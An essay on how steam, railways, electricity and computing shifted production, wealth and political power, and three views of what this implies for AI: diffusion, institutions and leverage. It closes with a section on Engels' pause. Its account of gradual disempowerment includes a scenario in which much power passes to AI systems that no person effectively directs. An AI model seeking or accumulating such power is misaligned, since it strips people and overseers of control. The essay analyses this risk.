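# What Past General-Purpose Technologies Tell Us About AI and the Concentration of Power

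## General-purpose technologies and the kinds of concentration

A general-purpose technology spreads across most of an economy, keeps improving for decades, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples, and many economists now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to join them. Each of the older technologies changed which firms dominated their industries, who grew rich and, less directly, who had a say in government. Much of the evidence on whether AI will concentrate wealth and power comes from that history, but it needs careful reading because "concentration" covers several different things and the older technologies took effect slowly.

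### What counts as a general-purpose technology

The usual definition comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (working paper 1992; *Journal of Econometrics* 1995). Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) restates it as a technology that spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and makes it easier to invent other products and processes.

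The last trait creates a loop. A better microprocessor makes it worthwhile to invent devices that use it, and those devices raise demand for better microprocessors. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) points out that inventors on each side collect only part of the gain, so they may invest less than would be best for the economy as a whole.

The definition does not draw a sharp line between general-purpose technologies and others. Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies have each trait to some degree. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worry that the concept is getting out of hand when lists include lasers and the factory system. Economists also classify railroads differently. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, treats them as an application of steam,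 while others list them separately. There is good reason to treat them separately in a history of power, because their finance and politics were so unlike those of a mill engine.

| Technology | Early landmark | Spread | Largest measured effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | James Watt's patent, 1769 | Level with water power in Britain by 1830 | Britain, after 1850 |
| Railroads | Liverpool and Manchester line, 1830 | About 7,000 miles of British track by the early 1850s | Britain, 1850–70 |
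| Electricity | Thomas Edison's New York power station, 1882 | Just over half of US factory power in 1919, nearly 80% in 1929 | United States, 1920s |
| Computing | Intel's first microprocessor, 1971 | Still spreading in the 2000s | United States, 1995–2004 |

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) test generative AI against the three traits of a general-purpose technology in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* and call the evidence suggestive. Improvement is the easiest trait to show, since the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. Adoption is harder to measure. A representative Census Bureau survey found about 17% of US firms using AI in March 2026, whereas a McKinsey survey weighted towards large corporations had found 88% a few months earlier. Much of that gap probably reflects the size of the firms, which is relevant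 to concentration.

### Why the gains came late

Watt patented his engine in 1769, and for sixty years it made almost no difference to British productivity. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1800 and 0.02 from 1800 to 1830. It added 0.38 points a year between 1850 and 1870, of which 0.26 came from railways.

Steam's small share of the economy explains much of the delay. To estimate steam's contribution to growth, Crafts multiplies the growth of steam power per worker by the share of national income that steam engines earned, then adds the savings from cheaper power. Between 1850 and 1870 steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year, but stationary engines earned only about 1.2% of national income, so the additional engines contributed roughly 0.06 percentage points a year (5.2 × 0.012). Cheaper power contributed about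 the same amount. Even rapid progress in a technology adds little to overall growth until the technology is a sizeable part of the economy. Steam stayed small because early low-pressure engines burned so much coal that water wheels could compete. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in 1830 and £8 in 1870.

These estimates leave out indirect gains, such as those from factories clustering together. Crafts thinks these gains also came mostly after 1850, so including them would strengthen the case for a long lag.

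Electricity took about forty years to raise productivity substantially, half as long as steam, because factories had to be redesigned to make full use of it. Manufacturers first used electric motors to turn the same shafts and belts that steam engines had turned, which saved little. The larger gain came from putting a separate motor on each machine, which let a firm build a light single-storey plant, arrange its machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the rest. Few owners would scrap a serviceable old plant for these benefits. David and Wright find that US manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to inputs of capital and labour for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. They credit changes in the labour market as well as electric motors. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages had risen sharply,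 and employers had new reasons to reorganise work and keep experienced staff.

By Crafts's estimates, computing raised productivity quickly. Information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. Its reputation for lateness comes from the economist Robert Solow's remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

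Part of any lag is an accounting effect. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), describes a "productivity J-curve". When a company pays staff to redesign its operations around a new technology, it records their wages as a cost but doesn't record the redesign as an asset, so measured productivity dips. Later the redesign raises output, but the accounts still omit the asset, so measured productivity overshoots. For earlier technologies, Syverson and two co-authors found that productivity could be understated for well over a decade.

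The productivity figures for AI are still ambiguous. US output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s, but Syverson notes that the acceleration began while AI investment was still small. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a Federal Reserve measure that excludes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure grew by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026. The J-curve is consistent with weak numbers at this stage, but it also makes the claim of a hidden gain hard to refute for years, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

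Because of the lag, early winners are poor evidence of how a technology affects power in the long run. Most of steam's effects came after 1800, so a survey of steam engine owners in that year would have missed them.

### Three kinds of concentration

Production concentration is the share of business assets or sales that the largest firms hold. Wealth concentration is the share of household wealth that the richest households own. Political concentration is higher when a smaller group can make binding decisions for a society without the consent of the rest.

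The best long record of production concentration comes from the United States. For *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) digitised a century of tax statistics that sort corporations by size. The top 1% of corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018, while the share held by the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Sales are less concentrated, with the top 1% accounting for 60% in 1959 and 80% in 2018. Concentration rose early in manufacturing and later in services and retail.

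| Average share of corporate assets held by the top 1% | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 74% | 85% | 93% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 70% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 46% | 57% | 80% | 87% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 49% | 44% | 54% | 74% | 86% |

The top 1% of US corporations is a large group. The United States had about 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so even the top 0.1% grew from about 460 firms to 5,800. An increase in the number of tiny firms could raise the top 1%'s share by itself. To check for this, Kwon and colleagues also measured the top 1% against the top 10%, and still found an upward trend. Studies of only the twenty or so largest companies tend to find a weaker trend. The century-long rise therefore concerns thousands of large firms and is weak evidence about what five AI developers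 might do.

Kwon and colleagues measure concentration, not market power, which is a firm's ability to charge well above its costs. One can rise without the other. For example, when a national chain opens a branch in a town with a single shop, national concentration rises, but the town gets more competition.

The evidence that production became more concentrated is clearer than the evidence on why. In an earlier draft, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2021) found that the rise in concentration in each industry tracked its investment in research and information technology, and that the yearly number of federal antitrust cases had no significant relationship with concentration. They inferred that economies of scale had grown stronger. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, and the number of cases is a crude measure of antitrust policy. In the published version, they leave the cause open.

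Household wealth is what a household owns, such as housing, deposits and shares, minus its debts. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Total Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* combines quarterly national balance sheets with a household survey that runs every three years. By that measure, the richest 1% of US households held 31.7% of wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since the series began in 1989. Newser's *The Wealth Gap in America Just Widened Even More* puts their holdings at about $55 trillion, roughly what the bottom 90% own together. Our World in Data's *Wealth share of the richest 1%* (2026) presents estimates from 1800 to 2024, using extrapolation or modelling where a country's data run out. The two series use different methods, so one can't be used to extend the other.

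No comparable percentage measures political concentration. Researchers can count the adults who are allowed to vote, and ask whether an election can remove the government and whether courts or a legislature can block a ruler's decision. Combining the answers takes judgement, so two careful people may score the same country differently.

### How they diverge, and how one becomes another

Between the 1930s and the 1970s, the top 1% of US corporations increased their share of corporate assets from 72% to 85%. For decades in the middle of the century, the richest 1% of households in Britain and the United States held a shrinking share of wealth, partly because of war, taxes, unions and schooling. Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* reports, using data from the economist Thomas Piketty, that the American household share began to rise again in the 1970s. Since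 then, US firms and US household wealth have both become more concentrated.

The mid-century divergence is less surprising given that a very large firm can have many owners, as Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means pointed out in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). According to Kwon, Zimmermann and Ma's summary of their own paper, Berle and Means estimated that the 200 largest non-banking corporations held 49.2% of non-banking corporate assets in 1930, and argued that ownership of such firms had separated from control. Production can concentrate while wealth spreads if pension funds and small savers hold the shares.

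Political power can spread while economic power concentrates. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 gave Black citizens in the American South an effective vote during decades when corporate assets were becoming concentrated in fewer firms.

Still, each kind of concentration can produce the others. A rich household can pay for election campaigns and expect access to politicians. A large firm can pay lobbyists to work on a rule that matters a lot to the firm but only slightly to everyone else, so nobody funds lobbying on the other side. The firm doesn't need rich owners to do this, since managers can spend a widely held company's money on politics. An owner of newspapers or television stations can influence which complaints the public hears about. An employer who dominates a town has power over its workers outside their jobs. Before Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872, an employer could find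 out how his workers had voted and dismiss them for it.

Political power also affects who accumulates wealth, because governments grant patents, charters and contracts and set taxes. Piketty told Stateline that if the very rich "capture the state and pay little tax", they can accumulate a lot easily, though he added that politics can reverse quite quickly. Emmanuel Saez, an economist at Berkeley, attributes the current American peak mainly to the stock market. The two explanations are compatible, since tax law determines how much of a boom shareholders keep.

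### The labour share, automation and new tasks

Most people own little and live on wages, so a technology's effect on the demand for labour matters a great deal to all three kinds of concentration. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay rather than to the owners of capital and land. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, so wages can fall while productivity rises if the labour share drops fast enough.

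Suppose ten people in a warehouse pack 1,000 parcels a day, and each parcel earns the firm $2. An eleventh packer would add 80 parcels, worth $160, so the firm will pay up to $160 a day to hire one. If all ten earn that wage, labour receives $1,600 of the $2,000, a share of 80%. The firm then installs packing machines. The same ten people, now loading machines and clearing jams, turn out 2,000 parcels a day, which doubles output per worker. But the machines do most of the packing, and an eleventh person would add only 50 parcels, worth $100. If wages fall to that level, labour receives $1,000 of the $4,000, a share of 25%.

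The packing machines are a case of automation, in which machines take over tasks that people did before. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo contrast automation with the creation of new tasks, in which a technology creates new kinds of work for people. If the warehouse could use its spare capacity to start a repair service in which one more worker brought in $180 a day, the value of a worker would be higher than before the machines arrived. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) applies this distinction to history. Mechanised weaving ruined the hand-loom weavers of Manchester, and British wages stagnated in the early Industrial Revolution while output per worker rose. From the later nineteenth century, new occupations such as telephone operator and machine technician became numerous enough to raise wages. Kishtainy judges that recent AI has been directed more at automation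 than at creating new tasks.

Automation need not reduce employment. Syverson notes that lower costs mean lower prices, and if customers then buy more parcels, there is work for more packers. Studies of the first couple of years of AI use found very little effect on employment in either direction.

Wages depend on what one more worker is worth to the firm, while the leverage of a strike depends on what the firm loses if everyone leaves. Before the warehouse had machines, a walkout by all ten packers cost it $2,000 a day in sales. Afterwards, a walkout costs $4,000 a day, as long as the machines still need people to load them.

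## Three views of what the past implies for AI

Most writers who use this history to forecast AI's effect on wealth and power hold one of three views. On the diffusion view, new technologies concentrate power early and spread it as they become cheap and widely used. On the institutions view, laws, unions and political rights determined who gained, not the technology. On the leverage view, power spread because elites needed people, and AI may end that need. Leverage is the power a group has because others need its work, taxes, military service or consent. The packers in the warehouse had leverage because their walkout stopped the parcels.

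The three views overlap, and several of the writers below hold parts of two. For example, someone could expect competition to make AI cheap and still expect most people to lose their say in government.

### The diffusion view

Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT's business school, makes the economic case in *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left*, an essay of August 2026. In steps, it runs:

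1. Early success with a general-purpose technology draws in more capital than the first firms can earn back, and rivals copy whatever works.
2. The overbuilding and the copying cut the technology's price.
3. Once the technology is cheap, customers gain from the lower price, and profits go to firms that own something scarce that people need in order to use it.
4. AI models are hard to protect and easy to learn from, so rivals will copy them too.
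5. Therefore most of the gains from AI will go to its users and to a wide range of firms, and no single developer will end up in control.

Economists call the scarce things complementary assets. Catalini's main example is the American railroads. By the estimates he cites, they earned a private return of 3.5% in 1890, while the return to society as a whole was 48%. A financial panic in 1893 pushed more than 100 railway companies into receivership. The tracks survived, and the retailer Sears used them to build a mail-order business with sales of $50 million by 1907.

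For AI, Catalini expects the scarce assets to be chips, data centres, customers and private information about what works. For example, an insurer that has twenty years of claims and knows which were fraudulent can use those records to train an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Catalini predicts that many such firms will match or beat the best commercial models on the tasks they care about, at lower cost. Suppliers would then sell ordinary AI by the unit, like electricity, and charge a premium for specialised work that draws on private data. The leading labs would probably keep the market for the most capable models "for quite some time", without dominating the rest of the economy.

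Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* gives a further reason to expect early leaders to struggle. A lab has to spend every dollar it earns on training its next model to stay ahead, and rivals catch up when growth slows. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, needed a rescue by 1980, even though its chief engineer had won a Nobel prize in 1979.

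Catalini's argument is better support for the claim that developers will lose power than for the claim that power will spread. In his railroad example, the Pennsylvania Railroad, then one of the most powerful corporations in America, lost a price war to Standard Oil. Within months the railroad was paying Standard 20 cents a barrel, even on oil it carried for Standard's rivals. Profits moved to the owner of a complementary asset, but that owner was close to a monopoly. The gains will spread widely only if complementary assets have many owners, and Catalini acknowledges that the chipmaker Nvidia is currently a scarce supplier to everyone else. He argues that a shortage of chips or data centres is visible, so high prices will attract new builders, although that takes time.

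He also expects governments to limit how powerful a lab can become, because a state that depends on a lab's models could compel access to them or nationalise the company. Either step would shift power from the company to the government, which could make political concentration worse.

Catalini thinks only regulation could drastically reverse or delay the usual pattern. Expensive compliance rules favour labs that can afford large legal departments, and a cap on the abilities of open-weight models would remove the labs' cheapest competition.

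Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect AI to follow the older pattern, but they put more weight on how slowly technologies spread. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, summarises their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* as treating AI as a general-purpose technology in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet. A review in Jotwell explains that they divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt it is diffusion. Progress at one stage does not guarantee progress at the next. If adoption takes decades, competitors have time to catch up and legislatures to react.

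The adoption figures so far can be read either way. About three and a half years after ChatGPT launched, 17% of US firms were using AI, according to the Census Bureau, whereas electric motors supplied under 5% of US factory power seventeen years after Edison's New York station opened. A share of firms is a different measure from a share of horsepower, and a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI very little, but the comparison gives little reason to think that AI is spreading more slowly than electricity did.

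Narayanan and Kapoor trust markets less than Catalini does. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan advised policymakers to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence", and to protect a free press and fair labour markets. He also warned that many proposed defences against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would concentrate corporate and government power, and that restricting who may have advanced AI would make any eventual shock more sudden. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, disagrees with the two but quotes a passage in which they reject technological determinism and stress the role of institutions, which places them with the institutions view on that point.

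### The institutions view

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at MIT, are the best-known holders of this view. The case that Acemoglu and Johnson, in *Power and Progress*, make from a thousand years of history comes to this:

1. People can develop a technology in more than one direction. It can take over workers' tasks, or it can help workers do more.
2. Those who control investment choose the direction, and they keep the gains unless something makes them share.
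3. In the past, most people gained when technology created new tasks and when unions, a wider vote, regulation and taxes restrained employers.
4. These conditions have weakened since 1980, and the leaders of the technology industry want machines that can do what people do.
5. Therefore AI will mainly enrich a few people unless workers, voters and governments change its direction and restore the restraints.

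Medieval watermills and windmills raised farm productivity, but peasants worked the land under compulsion and their living standards did not improve. The surplus helped pay for cathedrals. Workers fared much better with the electrified car plants of the early twentieth century. Henry Ford's assembly lines automated some jobs, but making and servicing millions of cars created many more, and strong demand for labour helped unions organise. Acemoglu and Johnson add that governments were by then restraining monopolies and taxing profits to pay for schools and health care.

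The book gives examples of inventions that brought nothing like shared prosperity, but Noahpinion's *Book review* objects that some of them are odd choices and points to the book's use of the German chemist Fritz Haber. Haber's method of fixing nitrogen made possible the cheap fertiliser on which much of the world's food supply now depends. A list of cases in which technology failed to help most people also can't show how often it failed without an equally careful list of successes.

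The latest statement of the view, *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), applies it directly to AI. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They sort technological changes into five kinds: those that make labour more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, let less expert people do expert work, or create new tasks. They argue that only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously good for workers, because it produces demand for expertise that nobody needed before.

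Their main illustration is aircraft maintenance. The United States had about 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. An airline might buy an imaginary product called the Aviation Maintenance Automator, which uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through each repair. Or it might buy an assistant that reads a trained mechanic's diagnostic data, suggests tests and handles the paperwork. Either product could keep the planes flying, but the Automator would make the mechanic's training nearly worthless, while the assistant would make it more valuable. The airline has little reason to count the mechanics' lost pay as a cost, so it may buy the Automator even if the assistant would be better for society overall.

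Acemoglu and colleagues give two reasons why the market will produce too little AI that assists workers. Leading firms expect to earn more from automating expertise, and the AI field treats machines that exceed all human abilities as its highest goal. They discuss nine policy directions, including changes to the tax code, more competition, a stronger voice for workers, and protection against firms using workers' expertise without paying for it.

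They also argue that AI is technically better suited to assisting people than to replacing them. An automated system has to be right almost every time, but a stethoscope or a laser level is useful even if it's imperfect, because a skilled person is using it. This is a sound point about unreliable AI, but it gets weaker as AI systems make fewer mistakes, so it can't support the institutions view indefinitely.

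The economist Joshua Gans objects on more basic grounds. After reading the paper, he was still not sure that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is. The paper's definition is based on preserving the value of expertise, which is not quite the same as protecting workers. In the aircraft example, the Automator is bad for licensed mechanics, but it opens the job to people who could never afford the training, and it might make flights cheaper for other workers.

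The institutions view also has a political side. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science preprint, argues that AI's need for computing has increased capital concentration and investment in fixed assets. It argues that this has intensified the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A software company that dislikes a new law can move its staff, but a company that has spent $50 billion on data centres can't move the buildings, so it has much more to lose from an unfavourable rule and more reason to lobby for a favourable one. The preprint concludes that AI may strain democracy unless governments gradually adopt protective policies.

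Catalini fears regulatory capture too, but he wants fewer rules that only large labs can afford to follow, while holders of the institutions view want rules aimed at those labs. For instance, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), who name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant model builders, propose barring model providers from unfairly giving their own applications better prices, speed or service than they give the start-ups that depend on them. Such a rule would place few burdens on small competitors, so both sides could agree on it.

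The institutions view is hard to refute because its prediction is conditional. Its supporters can credit policy if AI's gains spread and blame a lack of policy if they don't. The view also leaves open where the political strength for reform would come from. The economist Maximilian Kasy proposes democratic control over AI's objectives, including in workplaces and schools, though Autor (2026) remarks in a review of Kasy's book that faith in representative democracy may currently meet with derision. According to a passage quoted in the review, reformers need "strategic leverage over the profits" of whoever controls the technology. If so, a technology that removes this leverage also removes the means of reform.

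### The leverage view

That possibility is the centre of the leverage view, whose holders argue as follows:

1. Elites share wealth and power mainly when refusing would cost them more than sharing.
2. In industrial societies refusal was costly, because elites needed large numbers of workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom could withhold their cooperation.
3. Earlier general-purpose technologies replaced particular tasks and left that need in place.
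4. AI, together with robots, may come to do most of the work, including the work of policing, fighting and administration.
5. Therefore AI may remove the main pressure on elites to share, and the resulting concentration could be very hard to reverse.

In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel sets out an early version of the leverage view. He observes that dictatorship was the normal form of government for about five thousand years and that democracy has been common for about two hundred. The explanation he finds most useful comes from Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. The leverage view therefore borrows one of its main theories from the leading figure of the institutions view. When elites owned land, they had good reason to fear voters, who could seize the land and divide it. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to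 build the next one elsewhere, so industrial elites had less to fear from democracy. Refusing it also became riskier, because industry gathered people into cities and armies and made any disruption expensive.

Full automation would reverse both changes. Strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, and machines could put down protests. Elites would also have more to fear from voters, because redistribution is simple and tempting when most people live on welfare payments and a few live on investments. Garfinkel would bet against democracy lasting, but he is thinking in terms of centuries, and he warns that theories of why democracy arose are very hard to confirm.

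Garfinkel accepts much of what the diffusion camp says about the past. His Oxford handbook chapter, *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023), finds that earlier general-purpose technologies transformed economies, armies and politics very gradually and in a staggered way. But he disagrees with that camp about which precedent to use. He thinks that if AI replaces human labour in most domains, the closest comparisons are the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution as a whole, and electricity is too small a precedent.

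Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect the change much sooner, possibly beginning within a few years. They say that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people provide a return, through taxes or profits, and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. A government that relies on income tax has a financial reason to build schools, and a company short of engineers has a reason to offer them free meals and high pay. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior office staff first and then to replace people level by level. As that happens, governments would depend more on taxing AI companies and less on taxing wages.

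They cite a case from military history in which a technology changed who had leverage. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron made it possible to arm much of the population, and mass infantry displaced the chariot-riding elite. On their account, both power and wealth then became less concentrated, but they fear that AI resembles bronze rather than iron.

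Their main evidence, though, comes from rentier states, which live mostly on income from a resource such as oil and need little from their citizens. Many have poor public services and authoritarian governments, but their records vary a lot. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 a head each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each country the same autocrat had held power since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the units of text that AI models process, lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, though these figures suggest otherwise.

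Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute Oman's generosity to the threat of revolt. This supports the leverage view, since the sultan spent money on people who could endanger him. Norway supports the institutions view. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and its public fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

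Most of the countries developing advanced AI outside China are established democracies, like Norway, but Norway's experience with oil is a limited guide to AI. Oil provides only about 30% of Norwegian state revenue, and the government still needs Norwegians as soldiers, police and taxpayers. No oil state has been able to do without human soldiers and officials. Oil states therefore provide evidence about what happens when a government loses one reason to care about its citizens, but little about what happens when it loses every reason.

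In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) focus on soldiers and officials. People influence governments and markets explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because both need people to run them. A dictator who depends on soldiers can't treat their families too badly, and soldiers can refuse an order to shoot. A clerk can use discretion in applying a harsh law. Replacing these people with AI would remove checks on power that aren't written into any constitution. Kulveit and colleagues also think these losses of influence would reinforce each other, as companies that profit from automation use their money to sway the state and public opinion.

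Drago and Laine mostly picture a small group of people holding power, at least for a while, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think a great deal of it could pass to AI systems that no person effectively directs. In Kulveit and colleagues' milder scenario, people stay comfortable and elections continue, but most economic activity and most government decisions no longer respond to what people want.

An obvious objection is that companies need customers. Drago and Laine answer that the rich and powerful have goals of their own, such as security or settling Mars, and can trade land, energy, chips and robots among themselves. In such an economy, cafés would close while power stations prospered. Their answer to this objection seems right, because an economy needs demand, but not necessarily from most of the population.

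A better objection is that people would see the change coming and act while they still had leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two of the gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that all such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose power. Voters who are losing their jobs have a strong reason to interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies and states that slow down will lose ground to their rivals. *Position* concludes that governments should tax AI early, before they lose the incentive to do so.

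Holders of the view also disagree about how likely the outcome is. Drago and Laine call it the default if nobody intervenes. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar collapse of democratic and egalitarian institutions but treats it as unlikely, though very severe if it happened. The proposed remedies are less distinctive than the diagnosis. Drago and Laine want to give as many people as possible AI that raises their abilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome, and to strengthen democratic institutions, which Acemoglu and Johnson would support. Drago and Laine also want to make society more resilient to AI catastrophes, so that governments have less reason to centralise control.

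### Where the views part

Two camps reach opposite verdicts on the same decades of the British cotton industry. Catalini counts early cotton as a case of the gains spreading, because yarn prices collapsed and value moved downstream from the makers of steam engines. Acemoglu and Johnson count the first hundred years of English industrialisation as a failure, because the gains did not reach most workers. Both can be right, since yarn can be cheap while wages are low. But they disagree over whether higher wages and political rights would eventually have followed without unions, a wider vote and new laws.

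The best available evidence for deciding between the institutions and diffusion views comes from comparing places that had the same technology but different laws. A natural experiment would be better, because researchers can estimate a technology's effect when a historical accident, such as the route of a railway line, gives it to some places and not others. If wages rose by similar amounts whatever the local laws and unions, that would count against the institutions view. If the gains went mainly to places where workers could organise and vote, that would count against the diffusion view. For AI, the equivalent would be to follow pay in the same occupation across countries that adopt the same tools but differ in the strength of their collective bargaining.

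The institutions and leverage camps disagree about why rulers shared power. Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge that unions grew partly because demand for labour was strong. If that was the main cause, the institutions they admire were a product of leverage and may not outlast it. The leverage view would be much weaker if there were enough cases of groups winning rights when elites needed neither their work nor their military service, and of rights surviving after the need had passed. It would be stronger if rulers made concessions only after strikes, wars and threatened revolts, and withdrew them once the threat faded.

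Past technologies can't settle whether AI can replace most work. They can only suggest what to watch. After earlier waves of automation, people did the new tasks that emerged, so the leverage view becomes much more plausible if companies start inventing new kinds of work and giving them to AI from the outset. Forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable are little help for now, since *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* compares models that differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a guide to their thesis on Normal Tech, also caution against concluding too much from a single product. They found it strange that readers apparently accepted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was a disappointment.

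Drago and Laine suggest watching government revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 75% of revenue in Saudi Arabia. They expect AI to push ordinary countries towards the Saudi pattern. The measure is useful but slow, and a country can also raise the share from corporate taxes by changing tax rates or attracting multinationals' profits.

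People's leverage may not decline in step with employment. If AI did 95% of the work in an economy and people did the 5% that everything else depended on, those people could still stop the economy. But they might be a few thousand technicians, who could bargain for themselves and leave everyone else out. A government that had automated its army and police could ignore much of the population even while most people still had jobs. Evidence about soldiers, police and officials is therefore a better guide to political concentration than the unemployment rate.

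The remaining dispute is whether a lead in computing power lasts. Catalini thinks that shortages attract new supply. Brookings has published the opposite argument, that computing power starts as a technical advantage and becomes a moat, letting its owner determine whose models compete. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, only five companies have been able to spend what a leading model costs, and three of them have not succeeded despite the spending. So hardly anyone can compete for a lead without that much money, though having it doesn't guarantee one. The diffusion view would be less plausible if the same two or three developers stayed in front for years while their profit margins rose and open-weight models fell further behind. It would be more plausible if newcomers kept overtaking the leaders and prices kept falling.

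However, falling prices would not reassure someone who holds the leverage view. If ten AI companies competed fiercely to run the warehouse, its customers would get cheap delivery and its owner might make a good profit, but the packers could no longer bargain by withholding their labor.

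## Steam and the factory: did the gains go to owners?

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% and the average real wage by only 12%. Over the next sixty years wages grew faster than output, with real wages up 123% and output per worker up 90%. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) named the years of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who published an account of misery in English factory towns in 1845. Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap* (2019) treats the pause as a warning about AI. Economic historians disagree about how severe the pause was, and steam contributed less to it than one might expect.

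### Engels' pause

When wages grow more slowly than output per worker, labour's share of national income falls. If workers received 60% of income in 1780, and by 1840 wages had grown by a factor of 1.12 and output per worker by a factor of 1.46, their share would have fallen to about 46% (60% × 1.12/1.46). If wages then grew by a factor of 2.23 and output per worker by a factor of 1.90 between 1840 and 1900, their share would have risen back to about 54% (46% × 2.23/1.90).

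Allen's own series moves in much the same way. Labour's share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around 50% in the mid-nineteenth, then recovered to its old level by 1900. Capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%, partly at the expense of landowners. The profit rate (yearly profits as a percentage of the capital stock) rose from near 10% to more than 20%.

Nobody in 1800 kept national accounts, so Allen had to calculate profits by subtracting wages and rent from national income. He estimated total wages by multiplying the average wage by the number of workers, and total rent by multiplying the average rent by the area of farmland. If the wage figures are too low, the profit figures are too high.

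### Why wages might lag and then catch up

Allen thinks the pause would have happened even without the bad luck that some historians blame, such as the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive. An imaginary workshop with 100 machines, each run by one worker, shows the mechanism. If an invention lets one person run two machines, the owner needs only 50 workers and has no reason to pay them more, so the savings become profit. If the owner spends that profit on new machines, jobs return. Once the workshop has 200 machines, it needs all 100 workers again and output has doubled. To expand further, the owner has to compete for workers by raising wages.

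Allen thinks Britain was only a little less rigid than this workshop. Economists measure this rigidity with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour when their relative cost changes by 1%. It is zero in the workshop, and Allen estimates it was about 0.2 in Britain in 1810. He thinks it was this low partly because so much investment went into housing and other construction for growing towns, which had to be built for each new urban worker whatever the wage.

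Investment came from property income, since household budgets indicate that workers on average saved nothing. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about 20% of their profits and landowners about 14% of their rents. So when profits rose from 20% to 40% of national income, saving out of profits rose from about 4% to 8%of national income. Total investment rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By mid-century there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and wages began to rise with output.

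Population growth mattered too. When Allen runs the model without it, the pause disappears, because Britain no longer has to equip so many extra workers. *Considering the counterfactual* (Crafts and Mills, 2023) also finds that a surge in population held wages back. Crafts and Mills estimate that the economy could absorb population growth of only 0.4% a year without wages falling before 1760, and 1.5% afterwards. On that reading, industrialisation saved British workers from a much worse fall in wages. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were keeping up with output, so population growth can't be the whole explanation.

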